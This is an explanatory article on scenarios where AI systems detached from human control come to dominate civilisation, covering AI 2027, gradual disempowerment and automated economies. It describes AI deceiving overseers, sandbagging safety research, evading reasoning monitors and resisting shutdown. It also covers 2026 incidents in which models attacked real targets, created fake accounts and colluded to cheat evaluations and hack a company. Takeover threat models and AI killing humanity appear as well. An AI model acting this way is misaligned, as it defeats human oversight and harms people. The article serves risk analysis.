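# A civilisation dominated by AI minds detached from their human origins: the scenarios and how plausible they are

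## What a civilisation run by detached AI minds would be

A civilisation dominated by detached AI minds is a hypothetical future in which AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society, pursue ends that people did not choose, and no longer need people to keep them running. Humanity might be extinct, or alive and even comfortable but without influence over society's direction. No such civilisation exists, and the AI systems of 2026 depend on people to make their chips and supply their electricity. Philosophers, economists, AI researchers and novelists have described several ways that could change, often using similar words for different outcomes.

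An autonomous AI system is an AI that pursues goals over many steps without a person approving each one. AI systems are detached when their goals no longer depend on what humans want and they can survive without human support. A system can meet one of these conditions without the other. A program that copies itself from server to server against its owners' wishes meets the first, but it still relies on people to keep the data centres powered. A fully automated mine might run for centuries without human help but still dig up what its owners ordered, so it would meet only the second.

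### Three tests and four examples

Three tests distinguish this outcome from similar ones. The goals test is whose goals the important decisions serve, meaning decisions about energy, land, money, armed force and the design of the next AI systems. The survival test is whether the AI systems could carry on without human help, including for repairs and new hardware. The reversal test is whether people could still undo the arrangement. None of the tests depends on whether the machines are conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI could cause a catastrophe without being either.

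Whether people could reverse the arrangement is the hardest of these to judge. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who hand decisions to machines may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the deal, so the handover alone does not show that the change is permanent. Permanent disempowerment, in their sense, requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. If people never try to reverse an arrangement, one they could reverse may look the same for a long time as one they could not. Irreversibility of this kind is called lock-in, which means that a set of values or a distribution of power is fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change it.

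| Example | Do decisions serve ends other than people's? | Can the AI last without people? | Is it beyond people to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator with obedient AI | No | Perhaps | No, the dictator can |
| A benevolent AI guardian | No | Probably | Perhaps |
| Human extinction, then machines that soon fail | Briefly | No | Yes |
| A lasting AI society that ignores people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

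The dictator is the easiest of the four to confuse with AI dominance, since the hardware and the armies could be identical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", on which the first state or company to build superintelligence (an AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) gains enough power to disarm everyone else. The doctrine assumes that the operators can keep the system under control. A rival "extinction doctrine" largely shares the expectations about speed and power but rejects that assumption. The only difference between a human tyranny and a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against the will of the people in charge, may therefore be whether the AI obeys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable, unremovable totalitarian regime as an existential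 risk too, alongside extinction and permanent disempowerment. If a dictator dies without an heir and the machines keep following standing orders that nobody living can amend, the world has moved much closer to detachment.

An AI that acts as humanity's guardian is harder to classify. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes an early version, the "Friendly AI" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving superhuman system to hold, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world, and hoped to make it benevolent. He later proposed that such a system carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A guardian of this sort might outlast its makers and might refuse to step down, but its decisions would serve people. If what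 people would want on reflection differs from everything they say they want, though, a faithful guardian and a system with its own ends could act alike for years, making them hard to tell apart from outside. The best available test is probably whether the system's conduct would change if human wishes changed.

In the third example, people die out and the machines then stop working. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, examined how AI could cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, a technology site, the report lists four things an AI would need, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. An AI without that ability, or one that never aimed at extinction, might still help cause it by accident or through human use, then shut down when the power stations stopped. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the broader point that enough disruption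 can cause people to lose control without AI gaining it. AI could also take control before people die out. Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, notes that an AI already in control would not need to act quickly, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

Only the lasting AI society meets all three tests. In it, machines mine ore, make chips and design their successors, and what they build serves whatever goals the AI systems pursue. Such a society does not require the machines to be malicious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible economy devoted almost entirely to "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals", in which people might still be no poorer than they are now.

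### Extinction, disempowerment and AI dominance

Writers on AI risk often run these three together. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human extinction, in which no living member of the species remains, from irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people survive but can never restore the capacities a viable future needs, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence for good. They describe the state of the world with three quantities,

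$$(S_{\text{bio}}, C_{\text{civ}}, H_{\text{agency}}),$$

for biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Agency runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal, though nobody has calibrated the scale.

All three quantities concern people, so if humanity has died out, they are the same whether the machines have rusted or are flourishing. An immovable guardian and an indifferent AI society with a surviving human population could also both show high survival and near-zero agency. Identifying AI dominance also requires knowing whose goals the machines serve and whether they can last. AI dominance can come with or without human extinction. Where people survive, it always involves their disempowerment, but a human tyrant or a benevolent machine can also disempower people.

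The tests don't settle whether AI dominance would be a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential because they assume it ends humanity's prospects. They concede that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would need to define continuity and reclassify the outcome.

### What the "human origins" of an AI system are

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than from a written list of rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes the process. Developers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, mostly text, images and recordings made by people. In pre-training, a neural network (layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength) processes billions or trillions of these examples. A language model has to predict the next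 word, and each time it is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the connection strengths, called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose.

Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect the preferences of human judges or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs or a sum is right. The model ends up pursuing whatever the rewards happened to strengthen, which can differ from what the developers chose to reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models moved from simple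 gaming of their tasks to tampering directly with the reward, although rarely and under artificial conditions.

An AI agent is such a model joined to software that gives it memory, a web browser, control of a computer and a way to plan. A person sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks a step, takes it, looks at the result and picks the next. An agent's autonomy depends partly on what its operator permits. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an operator can give wide freedom to an unreliable system or closely restrict a very capable one.

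Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so a government or a market can be more or less aligned. Burden allows that the values in question may belong to one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a claim of alignment should specify whose values are meant. The dictator's AI, for example, is perfectly aligned with the dictator. Alignment also differs from control. Uuk and colleagues note that a system which robustly pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, but that sufficient safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control. Misalignment is therefore relevant to the goals test, but a misaligned system is far from detached as long as people can retrain it or cut its power.

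An AI system has at least four ties to its human origins: the data it learned from, the designers who chose its rewards, the purposes for which people run it, and the material support of chips, electricity, repairs and money. These ties can loosen at different rates. The data tie is already less direct than it was, because developers now train some models on text that other models produced. Amadori and colleagues report that believers in the dominance doctrine commonly expect AI systems to do most AI research, which would weaken the tie to designers. Material support looks like by far the strongest tie, because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

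A tie can loosen without AI minds becoming detached. A model trained only on machine-made data could still serve people well, and training on a great deal of human literature would not guarantee that a model kept serving anyone. The ties help explain why AI systems currently answer to people, while the three tests check whether they still do.

### How far present systems have come

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, cited an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. It listed multi-day projects and mathematics that needs new insight as beyond AI's abilities. As of December 2026, however, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global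 AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, points to new research on highly autonomous agents in cyber operations and on behaviour that undermines human control.

Evidence that such systems could escape control for good is much thinner. The February report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to do so. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including deception and self-preservation, and called the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The evidence on autonomous replication, the property closest to the survival test, came from two studies with conflicting results. The newest models in the 19 studies date from mid-2025, so the grades probably understate what systems can do now. Even so, copying software onto another computer is a very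 small part of what a system would need to do to live without people.

### From Butler's letter to eight cases

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, proposed in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to *The Press*, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected the machines to treat people kindly for as long as they depended on human care. A century later the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. It would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, presented machine successors as something like humanity's offspring. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought it naive to expect Good's machine to remain a human tool, and predicted that it would arrive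 between 2005 and 2030. He held that bans would fail because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever makes it first.

These were conjectures, and Burden recalls that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the visionary fringe. From 2000 onwards, alignment researchers tried to supply arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine need not be kinder. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources. They mostly imagined a single system escaping human control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such sudden takeovers with newer accounts in which humans gradually lose influence.

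Eight published cases now cover both kinds and some that fit neither. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned system abruptly seizes control from the people in charge. Work on automated firms examines whether an economy could run with neither human workers nor human customers, which would remove the main commercial reason for AI to serve people. The gradual disempowerment argument extends the same worry to governments and culture. In the case for evolvable AI, selection replaces design, and the systems that spread are the ones that remain, whatever anyone intended. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to look for the conditions under which selection would instead keep AI useful to people. The economist Robin Hanson describes value drift, a change in what a line of agents cares about as each generation shapes the next, which requires no rebellion. Proposals to give legal rights to digital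 minds, meaning minds that run on computers, raise the prospect of citizens who can multiply by copying themselves and gain power lawfully. In handover and succession, people give up control on purpose, some of them believing that the machines deserve to succeed them.

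## AI 2027: a misaligned AI seizes control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by five forecasters and writers, is a month-by-month story of how an AI company could lose control of its own systems. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings. People stay in charge in the "Slowdown" ending, while in the "Race" ending AI takes over and kills almost everyone. The writers finished the "Race" ending first, basing it on what seemed most plausible to them.

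*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, but a wrong prediction about Chinese spies, for example, does little to weaken the underlying argument about AI goals.

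### The Race ending

OpenBrain's strategy is to use AI to speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speed-up with a multiplier, which is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms with AI than it would without. At a multiplier of 10, the company makes ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress in one month. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual rate.

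| System | When it appears | Research multiplier | Alignment in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Often flatters its users |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not working against the company |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | Working against the company |

By March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments still need scarce chips and good judgement about what to try. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think roughly 50 times as fast as people, and the human staff can barely follow their work.

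OpenBrain trains each model to adopt a written specification of how it should behave, but most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, and the company can tell honest answers from merely plausible ones only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up with a jumble of drives, which AI 2027 summarises as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Agent-4 has almost no concern for what people want.

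Agent-4 conceals this. It does most of its assigned work well, since the staff would notice poor work and retrain it, but it holds back on the few lines of safety research that might expose it. It also plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than follow the specification. The older Agent-3, which helps monitor it, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also raise alarms, but these tools sometimes raise false alarms.

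A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is circumstantial, and DeepCent, which is building on a copy of Agent-2 that Chinese spies stole in February, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The Slowdown ending branches off at this decision, so it starts with the same misaligned system and the same rivalry.

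Agent-5 gains power largely by being useful. It excels at ordinary office politics and lobbying, and AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that it can talk anyone into anything. By December 2027 it advises senior officials, and AI 2027 says that month was probably the last in which people could have kept control. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing, and both governments let AI run new industrial zones full of robots.

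In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everyone, but the AIs design it to serve a compromise between their own goals. People live in luxury on a universal income while their leaders only appear to govern. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds people in the way of its expanding factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. By 2035 rings of satellites circle the sun, and data centres and laboratories cover the Earth. Human-like creatures bred for the purpose sit in offices and approve of everything they see.

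That society meets all three tests of a lasting, detached AI civilisation. People lose control about two and a half years before the killing, while the machines still depend on human workers. For much of that time life is better than it has ever been, and with each quiet week people become more confident that the AI is on their side.

### How the forecasts have fared

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people in every area, but *AI 2027* now notes that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by the authors' own organisation, AI Futures Project, put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. In August 2026 the organisation put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

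Some predictions did worse. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges its best AI researchers into one national effort, but the group conceded in August that this did not seem to have happened. The largest numerical error was in predicting a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. The group also now thinks AI was speeding up research less at the start of the story than the scenario assumed. But the estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months looks right.

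Their forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up progress. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers.

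The August update includes a simple way of checking such dates. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up coding, so that $u - 1$ is the gain. If the gain doubles every $d$ months from a starting value $u_0 - 1$, the time needed to reach a target $u^*$ is

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These give $5 \log_2 19$, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 the target is reached in roughly May 2028. The inputs are uncertain. For example, Kokotajlo regards a present speed-up of only 1.04 as something like a lower bound, whereas Anthropic staff gave answers averaging 4 in an internal survey. All the group's dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

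For more than a year, AI progress has run at three-quarters of the speed AI 2027 predicted, which is a good result by the standards of technology forecasting. But the predictions checked so far are mostly about the speed of progress, and AI 2027 describes its forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. The takeover comes in the later part, which nobody can check yet. AI research could speed up as the scenario describes and still produce systems that do what people want, so the case for a takeover depends on a separate argument about the systems' goals.

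### How training could produce goals nobody chose

Training strengthens whatever earns rewards. Two models could earn the same reward for different reasons, one because it is honest and the other because it gives answers its graders cannot fault. As long as the graders cannot tell the two models apart, training favours both equally.

*AI 2027* guesses at how training would produce a misaligned AI. Pre-training produces a model that can imitate almost any author. Early post-training then gives it a single character, that of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and *AI 2027* expects this to work. The problem starts when the company trains the assistant to complete long, difficult tasks, because being honest sometimes lowers its score. The model may come to count convenient phrasing as honest, or may put helpfulness above honesty when they conflict.

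Useful habits can also turn into goals. A model might begin gathering information and resources because they help it serve its users. Reasoning through that justification every time takes effort, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. The model then seeks resources whether or not anyone benefits. Similarly, people who start saving for a purpose can become attached to the money itself.

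After a certain point, further training may stop helping, because a model that understands what its trainers want to see can produce it while its other goals stay the same. AI 2027 compares this to a teenager who has learned to nod through lectures. It also cites early signs from real systems, including an OpenAI model that gamed its grading during training and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. It acknowledges that researchers have no consensus on which goals advanced AI would have.

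Much depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. In the story, Agent-3 and its successors think in long strings of numbers instead of English. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that first automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be considerably more hopeful. The evidence on this has become somewhat less encouraging. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. They did so largely in tests that instructed them to, and OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

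### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

An accidental goal, such as keeping code tidy, could be harmless. The argument for danger relies on instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Bostrom's idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making money would both get further with more computing power, and neither could pursue its goal if it were switched off.

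A toy calculation shows why this might be common. Suppose a system can reach $n$ different outcomes if it keeps running and only one if it is shut down, and its goal assigns each outcome a random value. Shutdown is then the best outcome with probability $1/(n+1)$. If $n = 99$, the system does better by staying on under 99 goals in 100. But developers do not pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. The calculation also assumes that the system's goal is about outcomes. A system that aims only to finish the next hour's task has little reason to seek a bigger power supply.

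Wanting power is also different from having a good reason to seize it. Let $C$ be the value to the system of continuing to cooperate, $S$ the value of a successful seizure and $F$ the value of a failed one. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C - F}{S - F}.$$

If cooperating is worth 10, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one nothing, the system needs a better than 10% chance of success to justify an attempt. Cooperating also keeps later opportunities open, which raises its value, $C$, so a system whose chances are improving should wait. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027, but people might still shut it down, so it waits and goes on being helpful.

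The scenario needs speed or coordination because a single misbehaving program usually has a poor chance. Its operators can switch it off, study what went wrong and retrain the next version. Agent-4's collective does a year of work every week, so it does about four years of work while a committee deliberates for a month. Coordination can help even without that speed, because hundreds of thousands of copies with a shared aim can staff a whole company and leave few insiders who would report the others. In *AI 2027* the individual copies do not resist being shut down. Only the collective tries to preserve itself, much as a company might outlast any of its employees. If AI systems were slow and acted separately, people would probably see several failed attempts before a successful one.

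Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, make this argument most strongly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say companies grow modern AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose what goals a system will end up with. Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to help people might likewise come to prefer some odd substitute for helping people, once it had the power to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world of living, free humans. They expect a superintelligence to win any conflict and humanity to get no second attempt if the first fails. They therefore call for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

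This argument is harder to refute than *AI 2027* because it doesn't depend on specific events such as Chinese spying or committee votes. Its weakest step seems to be the one from imperfect goals to goals that leave no room for people. Unlike evolution, AI training has engineers who inspect and correct each generation, and models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about what people value. A system that cared about people even slightly could keep them alive while giving up very little of its other aims. But slight concern could also take a form that nobody would welcome. In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the creatures in the offices exist because they satisfy some of Agent-4's leftover drives.

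### What models did in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported in October that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

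The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulated copies of the test and judged the model's stated reasons for this belief invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent behaviour in models from other companies.

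In the summer's other large incident, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Outside investigators spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a break-in that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on their tests and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

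These cases support some steps of the scenario better than others. Training can clearly produce models that prioritise finishing a task over obeying the limits on it, which is where Agent-4's misalignment begins. The Hugging Face case is the best evidence so far that large numbers of agents can coordinate on something their operators never approved, and that a leading company can miss it. A week is a long time if AI research is moving at Agent-4's pace. *AI 2027* depicted a company that was secure against criminal gangs and insiders by this point, but in August AI Futures Project judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents.

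Neither incident shows a stable goal of the kind Agent-4 has. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise AISI had set, and the OpenAI agents were trying to score well. Nothing in the published findings suggests that either would have kept gathering power after the test ended. In a separate assessment of several other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of its actions. In some cases the model tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

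This is a good objection to reading the incidents as the start of a takeover, but a system can do serious damage without a lasting goal. *AI 2027* also does not predict that AIs will have a settled plan to take over at this stage. In the story, Agent-3 only tries to look good, and Agent-4 is the first to scheme, after much heavier training on long tasks. The incidents are consistent with the scenario, but also with a future in which developers fix each problem as it appears.

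The concealment step has weaker support. In April 2026 AISI tested whether models would undermine AI safety research, which is what Agent-4 does. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family as Mythos 5, continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and its outputs were significantly more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. The later Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. AISI used only a limited number of constructed scenarios.

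### Whether newer models behave better

If developers are already fixing the problem, the rate of misbehaviour should fall from one model to the next, as it seems to have done for Anthropic's models. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, and both behaved better than Mythos 5 had. Such an improvement is consistent with *AI 2027*, in which Agent-3 deceives people less often as its honesty training goes on, but its makers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

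The real models raise a similar doubt, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In its April sabotage tests, AISI had also been unable to rule out that the models acted differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

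Test results, bad or good, are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that attacks because it sincerely believes everything around it is simulated might behave well in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, and their findings support this. If a model reaches the belief by bad reasoning, and attacks even where it acknowledges that real people would suffer, the belief may be more an excuse for the attack than its cause. Good results are even harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same falling rates of bad behaviour that developers hope to see.

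OpenAI's results are more mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Later in September 2026, AISI published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be correct, because they come from different tests and a model can improve on average while becoming more prone to one dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The falling rates are evidence that training helps, but they are much weaker evidence of how a system would behave if it knew it had a real chance to take control, because no test can convincingly offer one.

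### Whether rival AIs would check one another

OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors makes the takeover easier. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If several systems were nearly equal, none could easily overpower the rest. An AI with different goals would also have a reason to expose a rival's scheming, particularly if people rewarded it for doing so.

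But rivalry makes caution harder to choose. In the Race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running because DeepCent is only two months behind. If the gap were one month, a vote to stop Agent-4 would have been even harder to win. The AIs might also do better by making a deal with each other than by helping people. In the scenario, only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it keeps quiet and bargains for a share. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can cooperate against their operators' wishes, but those agents worked for one company, so it is little evidence of how systems with conflicting goals would behave.

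A deal of this kind requires the AIs to trust each other, so in *AI 2027* they jointly build a successor that is bound to honour the bargain. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this is impossible today and would require solving the alignment of superintelligence. Agent-4 needs the same solution earlier in the story, when it builds Agent-5 to serve its own goals. The Race ending therefore assumes that AI systems solve, within a few months, a problem that their makers failed to solve. They might, with 300,000 researchers working at 60 times human speed. If they could not, Agent-5 would be as dangerous to Agent-4 as to people, and Agent-4 would have a reason to side with the committee members who wanted to stop.

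## Automated firms: an economy without human workers or customers

The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on AI systems that hide their goals from the people who run them. People could also lose control of the economy through ordinary, open business decisions. A company lets software choose its suppliers because the software chooses better, and its rivals have to do the same. If this goes far enough, companies that no person really runs will do most of the buying, selling and building.

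Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that, in the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. People therefore do much of the producing and most of the buying, so the economy mostly supplies things people want. Firms pay people because they need workers, and sell to people because workers have money to spend. An AI that could do nearly every job more cheaply would remove the reason to pay people, and without pay most would have little to spend.

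### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines how such an economy could develop from software that helps managers. The software reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company then produces a version of the software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

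For a long time people benefit from cheap, plentiful goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition cases mainly depend on whether consumers are worse off. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the payment trail they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

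Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep up. In the second version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. Making one company's AI more careful would not be enough to stop it, because a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't.

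An economy could in principle keep running without human customers, because firms can buy from each other. A mine buys robots, the robot maker buys metal and electricity, and the power company buys robots and metal to build more plants. National accounts would record all this as investment, which could grow to nearly the whole of GDP while consumer spending shrank towards nothing, if machines could physically do all of the work. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all economically useful work), concludes that falling wages would weaken demand and that markets would need redistribution to stay stable. But purchases by firms could make up for the lost consumer demand.

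Firms would face pressures to automate besides competition with each other. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms have to pay taxes on human workers and follow safety and minimum-wage rules, while few such taxes or rules apply to AI. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained model for the cost of the computing power. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop learning the skills for it, which gives employers even more reason to automate.

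### Why owners might lose out

Competition would make a fully automated company efficient, but Critch's story doesn't explain why the owners would stop getting anything out of it. The company still has shareholders, and if its AI does what they want, the company can mine, trade and build at full speed and then hand them the profits.

Boards might gradually give up control. Checking decisions with the board takes time, so a board that fears falling behind competitors may tell its automated chief executive to check less often, even while wishing that every company would slow down. This is plausible for routine decisions. It is less plausible for a decision never to pay dividends again, because a board could review that once a year without slowing the company.

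Owners might also lose out without noticing. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that trial and error works well for goals people can quickly measure, such as increasing a client's wealth on paper, but badly for goals like increasing the client's real control over resources. Machine learning would widen this gap, because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whichever ones score best. Investors would still "own" shares in increasingly profitable companies. Some would try to use the profits to change the world, and their advisers would eventually manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

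Christiano expects people to notice some of these failures and correct them by choosing better measures or banning particular tricks. In time the system becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they hand that job to AI as well. People do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, because much of what the AI systems do looks like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

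The slow loss could also end suddenly. Christiano thinks training may produce some systems that seek influence and, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, gain it by being useful. An automated company might one day run off with the money. If a war or a serious cyberattack set off many such failures at once, people might not be able to recover. Catching small failures could make this worse, because people would see no medium-sized failure to warn them before a large one.

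This fills the gap in the production web, but it requires AI systems that mislead the people they work for, so it is partly a misalignment scenario. If commercial AI systems are honest with their clients, competition alone seems unlikely to take companies away from their owners.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for people in such an economy. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

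If the economy grew 100-fold while people's share of income fell to 2%, people would have twice their present total income but almost no say in what the economy builds. If the price of food, land and energy also rose fourfold relative to everything else, someone who spends everything on necessities could buy only half as much as today.

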